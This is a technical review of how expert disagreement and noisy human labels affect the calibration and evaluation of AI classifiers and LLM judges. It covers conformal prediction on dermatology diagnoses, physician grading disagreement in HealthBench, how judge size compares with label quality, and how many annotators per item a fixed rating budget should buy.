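This can happen even with an ideal classifier. Suppose the experts split 3–2 on every case, and the classifier predicts the split exactly, giving the majority diagnosis a probability of 0.6 and the other 0.4. Stutz and colleagues include a condition in the prediction set if its probability reaches a threshold, which is calculated from the probabilities the classifier gave the calibration labels. Voting removes the disagreement from those labels, so their probabilities are all 0.6, and so is the threshold. Every set therefore contains only the majority diagnosis, which covers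 100% of the voted labels but only 60% of the experts' diagnoses.

For the same reason, the earlier interval calibrated on the consensus contained only 64% of individual ratings. The problem is worse for diagnoses because there is no midpoint between a harmless growth and a cancer, whereas a mean rating of 3 is at least close to a 2 and a 4.

### Six dermatologists and one growth

Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth*, show a case on which six dermatologists gave these lists:

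| Dermatologist | Diagnoses, most plausible first |
|---|---|
| 1 | pyogenic granuloma; haemangioma; melanoma |
| 2 | angiokeratoma; atypical naevus |
| 3 | haemangioma; then a tie between melanocytic naevus, melanoma and bruising |
| 4 | a tie between haemangioma, melanoma and skin tag |
| 5 | melanoma |
| 6 | haemangioma; melanoma; melanocytic naevus |

Haemangioma is a benign growth of blood vessels, and melanoma is a dangerous skin cancer. To combine the lists, the researchers give a weight of 1 to first place, 1/2 to second and 1/3 to third, and tied conditions share the weight of their place. They add up the weights for each condition and divide by the total weight. The results, called plausibilities, estimate the label distribution.

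By this rule, haemangioma has a plausibility of 33% and melanoma 27%, and six other conditions share the remaining 40%. The voted label is haemangioma, although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed haemangioma. The label also depends on giving more weight to lists with more places. A list with three places has a total weight of 1.83, while the dermatologist who wrote only "melanoma" contributes 1. If every dermatologist counted equally, melanoma would come first, with 32% to haemangioma's 30%.

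Two of the study's classifiers had haemangioma among their three most likely conditions, so both were correct according to the vote. Only one also included melanoma.

Stutz and colleagues measured how reliable such votes are by using statistical models to draw many sets of plausibilities for the diagnoses, all consistent with the dermatologists' lists. In this case, haemangioma and melanoma could swap places from one draw to the next. The leading diagnosis was clearly uncertain in at least a quarter of all cases. A classifier's top-3 accuracy could differ by up to four percentage points between the best and the worst draw.

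### Coverage on 1,949 cases

Stutz and colleagues ran their main test of prediction sets on 1,949 cases with 419 possible conditions. The number of dermatologists per case varied. The researchers set the target coverage at 73% because the classifier's three most likely conditions included the voted label in 72.6% of cases. They calibrated on about half the cases and tested on the rest, repeating this with 100 random splits. To measure coverage of expert opinion, they added up the plausibilities of the conditions in each set and averaged the totals over the cases.

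| | Calibrated on voted labels | Calibrated on sampled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the voted label | 73% | about 84% |
| Coverage of expert opinion | 62% | 73% |
| Average number of conditions per set | 2.66 | 4.57 |

The 62% comes from a single split, but the average shortfall was similar, at about 10 points. In one example, the sets calibrated on votes left out melanoma even though experts had listed it. A method called Monte Carlo conformal prediction closed the gap, but its sets were 72% larger.

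The 84% figure is an estimate, based on the researchers' remark that the gap between the two kinds of coverage stayed about the same. Both methods use the same classifier and include every condition above a threshold, so the correction only changes the threshold. Calibrating on voted labels with a target of about 84% would have produced nearly the same sets, but no one could have known to choose that target without the individual opinions.

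A single threshold also can't guarantee that the extra conditions go to the disputed cases. Some sets still left out important conditions at the 73% target, which is low for medicine. Stutz and colleagues suggest a 90% target for such cases.

### Monte Carlo conformal prediction, step by step

1. Turn the expert opinions on each calibration case into plausibilities. If each expert names one condition, these are simply the shares of experts.
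2. Draw several labels for each case at random, in proportion to the plausibilities. The researchers drew ten. For the case with three votes for eczema and two for psoriasis, about six of the ten would be eczema and four psoriasis.
3. Treat every draw as a separate calibration example, so that 1,000 cases become 10,000 examples.
4. Look up the probability that the classifier gave to each drawn label, and sort these probabilities. For a target of 73%, the threshold is the value with about 27% of them below it, apart from a small correction for sample size.
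5. For a new case, include every condition whose probability reaches the threshold.

In the example where every case splits 3–2, about 40% of the drawn labels now have a probability of 0.4. The threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so every set contains both diagnoses.

Drawing one label per case also works, and the ordinary guarantee then applies in full. But the threshold varies with the labels drawn, especially when there are few calibration cases. Drawing more labels per case reduces this variation.

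A benchmark with one human rating per item resembles the version with one draw, provided that raters are assigned to items at random. Its labels are noisy, but they preserve disagreement across the benchmark. They are therefore better than majority votes for calibrating predictions of what the next expert will say. If several ratings per item exist, it is best to keep them all and calibrate on the individual ratings.

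### Why reusing a case weakens the guarantee

Split conformal prediction assumes that nothing distinguishes the new case from the calibration cases. Pooling ten labels per case violates this assumption, because each calibration photograph then appears ten times and the new one only once.

Stutz and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the enlarged set into ten ordinary ones, each with one label per case. In each set, the p-value of a candidate condition for the new case is roughly the share of calibration labels whose predicted probability is no higher than the candidate's. Ordinary conformal prediction excludes a condition if its p-value is at or below α, which excludes the correct label at most a share α of the time. Their Monte Carlo method is equivalent to averaging the ten p-values and comparing the average with α.

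The average of valid p-values is not always valid. Suppose two p-values are equal except when the first is below 0.20, in which case the second is 0.20 minus the first. Each is at or below α = 0.10 in 10% of cases, as validity requires, but their average is exactly 0.10 in 20% of cases. A classical theorem shows that averaging can at most double the error rate, however the p-values depend on each other. Coverage is therefore guaranteed to be at least 1 − 2α, which is 80% for a target of 90% and only 46% for the 73% target in the skin study.

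The observed coverage was close to 1 − α in every test. *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2025) calls the reason an open problem. For a large set of independent cases, the law of large numbers explains most of this result. The share of drawn labels above any threshold approaches the share expected in new cases, no matter how many labels each case contributes. The worst case matters more for small calibration sets.

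Setting aside some calibration cases can give a stricter guarantee. These cases show how the averaged p-values are actually distributed, so any deviation can be corrected. This brings the guarantee back to almost 1 − α, but it leaves fewer cases for setting the threshold and requires the cases to be independent.

### Averaging e-values instead

Gauthier and colleagues restore the full guarantee without setting cases aside. They replace p-values with e-values, which are non-negative quantities whose expected value is at most 1. The probability that an e-value reaches 1/α is at most α, because otherwise its expected value would exceed 1.

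The method gives each label a score that is higher when the classifier found the label less probable. The e-value of a candidate condition is its score divided by the average of all the scores, including its own. Each round of drawn labels gives one e-value, and the method averages them across rounds. Each e-value has an expected value of at most 1, and so does their average, however the e-values depend on each other. The prediction set leaves out a condition if its average e-value reaches 1/α. With α = 0.3, this happens when the condition's score is about 3.3 times the average score.

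The test used 857 disputed photographs from the 10,000 that Einbinder and colleagues had used. For each photograph, at least two categories had 10% or more of the annotators' votes. With a coverage target of 70%, the e-value sets covered about 90% of the labels and were larger than the Monte Carlo sets, which covered about 70%.

Running the Monte Carlo method with α = 0.15 is a simpler way to get the same 70% guarantee, since 1 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.70. Gauthier and colleagues expect that it would cover about 85%. The e-value method is theoretically neater, but its coverage overshot the target by more.

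| Method | Proven coverage | Observed coverage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| One drawn label per case | 1 − α | about 1 − α | depends on the draw |
| Several labels, averaged p-values | 1 − 2α | about 1 − α | weaker guarantee |
| Several labels, with cases set aside | almost 1 − α | about 1 − α | fewer cases for the threshold |
| Several labels, averaged e-values | 1 − α | well above 1 − α | larger sets |

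### Expert opinion and the patient's disease

All these guarantees apply to labels drawn from the plausibilities. They don't establish how often a set contains the patient's actual disease, which usually remains unknown because confirming it would take invasive and expensive tests.

Experts can also be wrong together. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* compares ordinary magnified skin images with ones that neural networks consistently misclassified. On the ordinary images, dermatologists' agreement (kappa) was 0.61 with the reference diagnosis and 0.46 with each other. On the misclassified images, the figures were 0.08 and 0.28. The dermatologists apparently agreed with each other more than with the reference diagnosis on these images, so a prediction set that covered their opinions could still omit the reference diagnosis.

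The choice of weights also matters, as the melanoma case showed, and other researchers can test alternatives only if they have the original lists. Google DeepMind's *Evaluation and calibration with uncertain ground truth*, a public code repository, provides them for 1,947 cases, along with the classifiers' predictions but without the photographs. For *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026), however, the researchers had to reconstruct which diagnoses came from the same dermatologist. They ended up with 78 of 318 suitable cases, and these were more disputed than the rest.

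### Physicians grading chatbot answers

Physicians also disagree about the material that AI judges assess. HealthBench, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests chatbots on health conversations. An AI judge decides whether a reply meets criteria such as sending the user to emergency care when necessary, and physicians have graded some of the same replies as a check. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. The grades cover 29,511 cases, each with one reply and one criterion, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases.

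In the analysis, differences in physicians' overall strictness account for 2.4% of the variance in grades, and differences between criteria account for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% is specific to the case.

This last figure overstates the disagreement because it includes real differences in quality between replies. Even when two physicians agree that one reply meets a criterion and another doesn't, the difference between the replies adds to the variance. Two physicians give different grades about 22% of the time, so the annotator variance is roughly half of that, or 0.11, out of a total of 0.18.

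| Source of variance | Share |
|---|---|
| Physician's general strictness | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that physicians agree on | just over 20% |
| Disagreement about the particular case | just under 60% |

A single physician's grade therefore has a reliability of about 0.39. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a similar figure, 0.43, for clinicians in another medical evaluation.

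Replacing or correcting harsh graders would hardly help, since general strictness matters so little. Leaving out the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points. Disputed cases are also hard to predict. A model based on features such as the length of the reply did only slightly better than chance, and one based on the meaning of the text did no better than chance.

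Missing information made a clearer difference. For some conversations, a separate group of physicians had recorded whether there was any uncertainty and whether more information could resolve it.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only genuine medical ambiguity | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

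Genuine medical ambiguity had no visible effect, which seems to conflict with the skin study. This is probably because the physicians were answering a different question. Physicians who don't know what is wrong with a patient may still agree that a reply handled the uncertainty well. The criteria about expressing uncertainty had the lowest disagreement of the seven groups.

Borgohain and Mariathas note that these categories explain only 3.4% of the variation in disagreement, but the practical effect could be larger. If filling the gaps lowered disagreement in the third group to 13.2%, disagreement over all three groups would fall from about 19% to 13%, almost a third. This assumes that the gaps cause the disagreement and that benchmark builders could fill them all.

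The cause of most of the disagreement is unknown. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't show how much of it comes from individual physicians being inconsistent. It may be a lot, since in one study of breast biopsies, pathologists who re-examined borderline samples repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. Also, 94% of the cases have just two graders, so most disputes are ties.

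When the two physicians disagree, any answer from the judge matches one and contradicts the other. This is an extreme case of the point in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) that an expert and a random labeller may score the same when the reference answers are uncertain enough.

Ties also limit the score a judge can reach. GPT-4.1, the judge in HealthBench, had an F1 score of 0.709, averaged over "met" and "not met", and Borgohain and Mariathas attribute this mainly to physician disagreement. Ties alone can't explain the score. If every case had two graders, a judge that matched them whenever they agreed would score roughly 0.80 to 0.86, depending on how it answered the ties. The true limit is lower, because two physicians sometimes agree by chance when a third would disagree. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic, so the judge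 was within the human range. Two grades per case aren't enough to tell how much of the remaining shortfall is judge error.

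## Judge size compared with label quality and task

Larger judges usually make smaller errors, but noisy labels can hide much of the improvement. On one benchmark with three annotators per item, replacing a small judge with a much larger one from the same family reduces the gap between judge and label by roughly as much as using three annotators instead of one. In the only family with an even larger model, going from 70 to 405 billion parameters didn't help.

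### GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

Sheng and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the smaller GPT-4o mini on the SummEval news summaries. They gave both judges five prompts that reworded the same instructions and built R2CCP intervals over 30 random splits. The table shows the interval widths averaged over the five prompts, along with GPT-4o mini's widths from their main results.

| Criterion | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, main results |
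|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Fluency | 1.06 | 1.07 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 2.39 | 2.39 | 1.97 |
| Coherence | 3.02 | 3.00 | 2.62 |

The two judges' interval widths are almost identical, and coverage is always between 88.6% and 90.1%. Sheng and colleagues conclude that the models produce similar intervals and that GPT-4o mini is insensitive to the prompt's wording.

The last column casts doubt on this. GPT-4o mini's intervals are wider in the comparison than in the main results, by about as much as we would expect if the judges' scores had carried no information. To estimate the width for a useless judge, we can divide the main widths of the three original judges by √(1 − r²), the factor used earlier for a judge with a correlation of r. This gives 3.05 to 3.07 for coherence and 2.35 to 2.41 for relevance, very close to the widths of both GPT models in the comparison.

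This is a rough calculation, and an undescribed difference in the set-up could also have widened the intervals. But if the log-probabilities in these runs were uninformative, for example because they were extracted incorrectly, two judges of very different quality would still have had intervals of the same width. The correlations from the same runs would show whether the log-probabilities were uninformative.

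### Size within a model family

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test. They asked 54 models to compare 1,994 answers with reference answers and score them as wrong, partly right or right. The answers came from systems that look up documents before responding. Three expert annotators had scored each answer in the same way, with an alpha of 0.79.

If we treat alpha as the reliability of a single rating, annotator noise accounts for 21% of the variance in single-annotator labels. We can then use the judge's correlation with the three-person mean to roughly estimate the judge error that would remain after a linear correction of its scores. The last column shows this remaining error as a share of the same variance.

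| Judge | Kappa with individual annotators | Correlation with mean of three | Judge error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 40% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.83 | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 16% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.56 | 0.61 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 0.88 | 13% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.73 | 0.80 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.80 | 0.87 | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 15% |
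| GPT-4o mini | 0.71 | 0.80 | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.82 | 21% |

In each of the three open families, judge error is larger than annotator noise for the smallest judge and smaller for the largest. GPT-4o improves little on GPT-4o mini here too, so this pair would be a poor test of whether size matters even without the problem on SummEval. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 are further apart, with kappas of 0.70 and 0.79.

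The table uses the same estimates to show how much a larger judge or better labels would reduce the typical (root-mean-square) gap between judge and label.

| Judges | Larger judge, one annotator | Larger judge, three annotators | Smaller judge, three annotators instead of one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7B to 72B | 23% | 31% | 12% |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 17% | 25% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 70B | 12% | 17% | 17% |

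With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, moving from one annotator to three would reduce the gap by 22%, while switching to the 405B model would not reduce it. The two changes are not interchangeable, though, because adding annotators does not improve the judge.

The labels don't explain why the improvement stops, since a perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.96 with the three-person mean and the best of the 54 reached only 0.88. Four judges, including Gemma 3 27B, agreed with individual annotators slightly more than the annotators agreed with one another (0.80). Han and colleagues call these judges "super-consistent" and leave open whether they are more reliable than a person or miss legitimate differences of opinion. A judge only has to be close to the consensus to exceed the agreement between annotators, as with a Human-Ceiling Agreement above 1.

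This benchmark probably favours AI judges, because checking an answer against a reference leaves less room for opinion than rating a summary's coherence. Llama 3.1 8B and 70B also generated some of the answers they judged.

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested judges on a more subjective task, asking them, among other questions, how well summaries of public opinion represented a particular person's view. It found that larger judges agreed more with people and that Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters did poorly on every question. No judge's correlation with the human ratings exceeded 0.4. The low correlations could come from the judges or from the ratings.

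Size also helps less with predicting disagreement. Ni and colleagues tested models with 8 to 671 billion parameters on five datasets. Larger models better predicted how annotators would split, but the gain was clearer for predicting the majority label and weaker on strongly disputed items. On one set of randomly chosen items, larger models were significantly worse at predicting disagreement.

### How noisy labels hide a better judge

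In the example used earlier, the judge error had a standard deviation of 0.6 points and the annotator noise 0.9. Suppose a new judge halves the error to 0.3. The 90% intervals would change as follows:

| Annotators per label | Width with the old judge | Width with the new judge | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.56 | 3.12 | 12% |
| 3 | 2.61 | 1.97 | 24% |
| 8 | 2.23 | 1.44 | 36% |
| Unlimited | 1.97 | 0.99 | 50% |

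With one annotator, a judge that is twice as accurate looks only slightly better. Kumar and colleagues found similar widths for three judges on the single-annotator benchmark MLLM-as-a-Judge, but this is therefore weak evidence that the choice of judge is unimportant.

Gemini and Phi-4 differ more in correlation than in interval width. Gemini's correlation was 0.459 and Phi-4's was 0.303, while Gemini's intervals were 9% narrower. Label noise shrinks both correlations by the same factor, so Phi-4's true correlation is also about two-thirds of Gemini's. If a single rating on this benchmark had a reliability of 0.4, which is a guess, noise-free labels would make Gemini's intervals about 22% narrower than Phi-4's.

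Even with three annotators, noise in their average label can hide part of a judge's improvement. For coherence in SummEval, the DeepSeek judge's corrected scores had a mean squared error of 0.60, compared with 0.79 for GPT-4o mini. By the earlier estimate, about 0.24 of each figure is noise left in the experts' mean. DeepSeek's squared error excluding that noise is therefore about a third smaller than GPT-4o mini's, but its intervals are only 12% narrower.

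The number of annotators needed depends on how much they disagree. The nine people in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* agreed so closely that one of them would be enough. With that one person's labels, if the variance of the judge's error were 36% of the real variation between items, halving the error's standard deviation would narrow the intervals by about 44%.

Single ratings can still show which of two judges is better. When both judges are scored on the same labels, annotator noise adds the same amount A, on average, to each judge's squared error, so it cancels when one error is subtracted from the other. In the example, the new judge lowers the mean squared error by 0.27 whether each label comes from one annotator or eight, but measuring that difference precisely takes more items with one annotator. Researchers who want to know whether a larger judge is worth its cost should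 compare squared errors or correlations as well as interval widths.

### Newer models and training for evaluation

The effect of a judge's size is easy to confuse with other differences between models. The judges in the Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 series come closest to a controlled comparison, because the models in each series share much of their design and training. But the larger models are also better at many things besides judging, so comparing them doesn't reveal whether they judge better because they know more facts, because they follow the instructions better or for some other reason.

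In tests by Han and colleagues, newer versions of a model were not consistently better judges. Three generations of Llama with 70 billion parameters had kappas of 0.81, 0.80 and 0.79, from oldest to newest. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4 had 0.72, GPT-4.1 had 0.79 and GPT-5 Chat had 0.72. The differences between the Llama models are small enough to be partly chance, but the drop from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 Chat is too large for that. Newer models also did not consistently beat older ones at judging code summaries and commit messages.

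Han and colleagues conclude that architecture and training matter more than the number of parameters. Some small models did beat larger ones from other families. Qwen3 4B, for example, had a kappa of 0.75, ahead of Gemma 3 12B. But the 54 models differ in too many ways to show what caused this, and in each of the three families in the table, the smallest model did worst.

Kumar and colleagues make a similar claim about training a model specifically to evaluate. Their evidence is that LLaVA-Critic did much better on the Polaris captions than Phi-4, a general-purpose model twice its size. On MLLM-as-a-Judge, however, Gemini, which is not a specialised judge, had a higher correlation than either. These results show that a small specialised judge can beat a larger general one. Researchers would have to test the same model before and after training to measure the effect of the training.

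### Where the variance in judges' scores comes from

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variance of scores among its sources. In the version that *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) describes, several judges score the same responses with several prompts, and each combination runs more than once. The analysis then estimates separate variances for:

- the responses, meaning real differences in the scores they receive on average
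- the judges and the prompts, meaning how strict each is overall
- the interactions, such as one judge ranking the responses differently from another
- repeated runs of the same judge with the same prompt

Strictness doesn't affect how a judge ranks the responses, but interactions do. Running one judge repeatedly with the same prompt doesn't reveal either problem, because the judge can make the same mistake every time.

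*CyclicJudge* (2026) reports variances for answers by five models on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. Converted into shares, they are:

| Model that wrote the answers | Test question | New answer to the same question | Judge's strictness | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 36% | 6% | 22% | 35% |
| Llama | 32% | 9% | 18% | 41% |
| GPT | 39% | 5% | 21% | 35% |
| Gemini | 27% | 0% | 29% | 44% |
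| Claude | 24% | 0% | 26% | 50% |

Differences in strictness between judges account for 18% to 29% of the variance. Among the physicians who graded HealthBench replies, they accounted for only 2.4%, although those grades were either "met" or "not met", so strictness could affect them less. The judge's share also depends on how varied the answers are. In absolute terms, the judges differed less over Claude's answers than over Qwen's (a variance of 0.43 compared with 0.95). Their share is still larger for Claude because the scores for its answers varied less from question to question.

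Much of the variance in a judge's scores can come from inconsistency. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had two judges score answers to 29 questions 50 times each. Differences between questions made up 55.3% of the variance, and the other 44.7% was variation within questions, which the study attributes to randomness in the judges. That attribution is probably a little too high, because noise made up only about 42% of the variance for GPT-4o mini and 23% for GPT-4.1 mini when each was analyzed separately. The pooled figure seems to include something else, such as a difference in strictness between the judges. By the Spearman–Brown formula, averaging five runs would reduce those shares to about 13% and 6%. This is much cheaper than hiring annotators, but it removes only the random part of the judge error.

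Prompts seem to matter less than the other sources of variance. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a basic prompt, one with instructions to reason step by step, and one with additional material. It found that the choice of prompt explained little of the variance, even counting its interactions with the model. This applies to prompts that present the same question in different ways, not to prompts that add a criterion, which changes what the judge measures.

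The shares from MT-Bench and from the repeated scores describe how judges differ from each other and how each judge's own scores vary. They involve no human ratings, so they can't be compared with annotator noise, and a judge whose scores vary little could still be consistently wrong. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, therefore tests stability separately from agreement with people.

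*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) offers a statistical model that can include both people and AI judges. It estimates how strict each grader is, how hard each item is, and whether particular graders treat particular items differently. In one example, people and judges had an alpha below zero. Removing each grader's general strictness raised it substantially, so the graders mostly agreed on how to rank the items but used the scale differently. The examples in both this paper and its later version, *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use simulated data, so neither measures how much of the variation comes from items, annotators and judges.

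### Combining judges

Averaging the scores of several judges should cancel some of their errors if those errors differ. Two studies tried to narrow intervals by combining judges, but they used different methods and apparently got different results.

Kumar and colleagues fed the log-probabilities of several judges into one R2CCP network, on the single-annotator image benchmark.

| Judges | Numbers fed in per item | Interval width |
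|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5 | 2.85 |
| LLaVA-Critic and Gemini | 10 | 3.02 |
| LLaVA-Critic | 5 | 3.05 |
| Phi-4 | 5 | 3.13 |
| All three | 15 | 3.14 |
| LLaVA-Critic and Phi-4 | 10 | 3.18 |

No combination of judges did better than its best judge alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that, with limited calibration data, the weaker judges added more noise than information. A network with enough data could learn to ignore an unhelpful judge, so the wider intervals reflect the difficulty of learning from about 2,900 noisy labels and don't show that the weaker judges had nothing to add.

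Liu (2026), in *Robust Conformal Consensus*, combines finished intervals instead:

1. Build a separate interval for each judge, using 40% of the items for calibration.
2. Average the lower ends and the upper ends, giving more weight to judges that have tended to agree with the others.
3. On another 10% of the items, measure how far the human labels fall outside or inside the averaged interval, and widen or narrow it to reach 90% coverage.
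4. Test the result on the remaining half.

Liu used the same three judges and the same SummEval ratings as Sheng and colleagues. With R2CCP, the widths were:

| Criterion | Narrowest single judge | Average of the three judges | Combined interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Fluency | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Relevance | 1.97 | 1.98 | 1.98 |
| Coherence | 2.30 | 2.45 | 2.44 |

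Liu describes the combined intervals as more stable, but they are no narrower than the average judge's. Averaging the ends of three intervals always gives their average width. If the judges' errors had cancelled out, the averaged intervals would have covered more than 90% of the labels, and step 3 would have narrowed them.

The coverage figures are another reason to treat the results as poor evidence about what the method can do. With CHR, another interval method, the combined intervals covered only 74% of the labels on a set of reasoning questions. Liu counts this as an improvement because the Qwen judge alone reached 72.7%. But DeepSeek alone reached 76.5%, and step 3 should have raised coverage to about 90% whatever the original intervals were. The single-judge figures are also identical to those of Sheng and colleagues, even though Sheng and colleagues calibrated on half the items and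 Liu on 40%.

A simpler design would average the judges' predictions first and then calibrate one interval around the average. Whether this helps depends on how similar the judges' errors are. Suppose three judges each have an error of 0.6 points, as in the earlier example, and any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5. Averaging lowers the error variance from 0.36 to 0.24. The interval would narrow by only 5% with one annotator per label, from 3.56 to 3.37, and by 14% with eight, from 2.23 to 1.92. If two of the judges had errors of 0.9 instead, the average would have an error variance of 0.43, which is higher than the best judge's 0.36.

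## How many annotators per item a fixed budget should buy

A benchmark builder who can afford 1,000 ratings could get one rating for each of 1,000 items or five for each of 200. One rating per item is usually the better choice for estimating an average score or finding the better of two judges. To see how noisy the labels are, the builder also needs a second rating on some of the items, which adds little to the cost.

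### The case for one rating

Let B be the total number of ratings and K the number per item, so that there are B/K items. As before, V is the variance of the consensus across items and A is the annotator variance. The choice of items adds V divided by B/K, or KV/B, to the variance of the benchmark's average score. Annotator noise adds A/B, because the average includes B ratings however they are spread over the items. Therefore:

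variance of the average = (KV + A)/B

A larger K increases the first term and leaves the second unchanged, so K = 1 is best. With V = 1, A = 0.81 and 1,000 ratings, the standard error of the average is 0.043 with one rating per item, 0.062 with three and 0.104 with ten.

Spreading a fixed number of ratings over more items also makes it easier to tell two judges apart. In the earlier example, a new judge halved the old one's error, which lowered the mean squared error by 0.27. If the two judges' errors are independent and normally distributed, this difference is 3.6 standard errors for 300 ratings at one per item, 3.1 at three per item and 2.3 at ten.

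In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proved a similar result for choosing the more accurate of two binary classifiers. Suppose the better classifier is right on 60% of the items where the two disagree, and each human label is correct 80% of the time. With one label on each of 300 such items, the better classifier wins about 98% of the time. With three labels on each of 100 such items, the majority vote is correct 90% of the time, but the better classifier wins only about 95% of the time.

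The same pattern holds in human evaluation studies. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that studies with one rating per document gave consistently more stable rankings than studies with two ratings on half as many documents.

The formula assumes that preparing an item costs nothing. If it costs as much as c ratings, the best K is √(cA/V). A question that an expert has to write might cost as much as ten ratings, and about three ratings per item would then be best in the example.

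It also assumes that the noise in different ratings is independent, which is false if a few people do all the rating. Suppose 0.08 of the annotator variance comes from some people being stricter than others. If ten people share the 1,000 items, the standard error rises from 0.043 to 0.099, because differences in strictness don't average out well across so few people. With 100 people, it is 0.050. A benchmark with one rating per item therefore needs many annotators.

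### What one rating per conversation would miss

One rating per item provides no human baseline, as noted for the code summaries. It also can't show how an item's labels are distributed or produce an interval of the right width around the consensus.

Safety ratings show how much this can matter. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains ratings of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one part, 123 people in the United States each rated all 350 conversations on 16 safety criteria, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems. The researchers excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as rushing or giving every conversation the same label, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second part has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each, from raters in India and the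 United States.

If 30% of people consider a conversation unsafe, a single rater will probably call it safe, the same label it would get if everyone considered it safe. A panel of 104 raters would show the difference clearly.

A later study fitted a distribution to these ratings, and under it two randomly chosen raters would agree only about half the time. A judge that matched 51% of single labels would look poor, even though it would agree with people about as often as they agree with each other.

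Aroyo and colleagues also found that Latine raters agreed with one another significantly more than other groups did. They could not have found this with one rating per conversation, because no two members of a group would have rated the same conversation.

This level of detail is expensive. The 104 ratings of 350 conversations add up to 36,400, enough to label 36,400 conversations once.

### Simulations that favour large panels

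Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, used simulations to find the best way to divide a budget. Their method, which builds on a simulator that Wein and colleagues published in 2023, works roughly as follows:

1. Fit a statistical model to a real dataset, to describe how people's ratings vary within and between items.
2. Draw N simulated items with K human ratings each.
3. Draw responses from two simulated AI models. Model A's responses follow the same distribution as the human ratings, while random changes make model B's slightly worse.
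4. Score both models against the human ratings and record the difference.
5. Repeat this many times, and compare the results with runs that mix the two models' responses at random. This gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the models were equally good.

The budgets ranged from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with up to 500 ratings per item. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the best number of raters at that budget. One measure compares majority votes, and the other, total variation, compares the full distribution of responses.

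| Dataset | Majority vote: budget | Raters per item | Full shares: budget | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive texts, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two raters per item are best for the majority vote on every dataset except the last, which has 12 categories. With that many categories, votes are probably so scattered that finding the most common answer takes many raters. For comparing the full share of votes each category gets, large panels are better on all five datasets.

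Korn and Welty (2026) summarise these results in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that more than ten are often necessary, but that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if they are divided well between items and raters.

However, those 1,000 ratings would cover very few items. For toxic comments, 120 raters per item leaves only eight comments, and the best design for the last row has a single tweet. So few items are enough in the simulation because model B tends to be worse across all items. With real judges, one may be better on insults and the other on political jokes, and eight comments can't show which is better overall.

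Another result from Pandita and colleagues suggests that ten raters per item is a poor compromise. They allocated 2,500 ratings to simulated toxic comments in several ways and counted how often model A scored better than model B.

| Raters per comment | Comments | A ahead on majority vote | A ahead on full shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,500 | 86% | 86% |
| 5 | 500 | 70% | 78% |
| 10 | 250 | 65% | 77% |
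| 25 | 100 | 56% | 77% |
| 100 | 25 | 41% | 82% |
| 250 | 10 | 23% | 87% |

The two measures are equivalent with one rater, because each comparison is then either a match or a mismatch. Comparing full shares works less well with 5 to 100 raters than with one, and only about as well with 250 as with one. The low figures for the majority vote probably include many ties, since there are few comments to separate the models.

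The best K also depends on whether the goal is to detect a difference or to estimate its size precisely. For full shares on DICES, 80 raters per item gave the lowest p-value, but 7 gave the narrowest confidence interval.

*How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that, for numerical ratings, comparing models by their average absolute error required at least 25 raters on each of 1,000 items. At a fixed budget, increasing the number of raters per item to as many as 100 improved the test. When the comparison instead counted the items on which each model was closer to the human average, more items were better than more raters.

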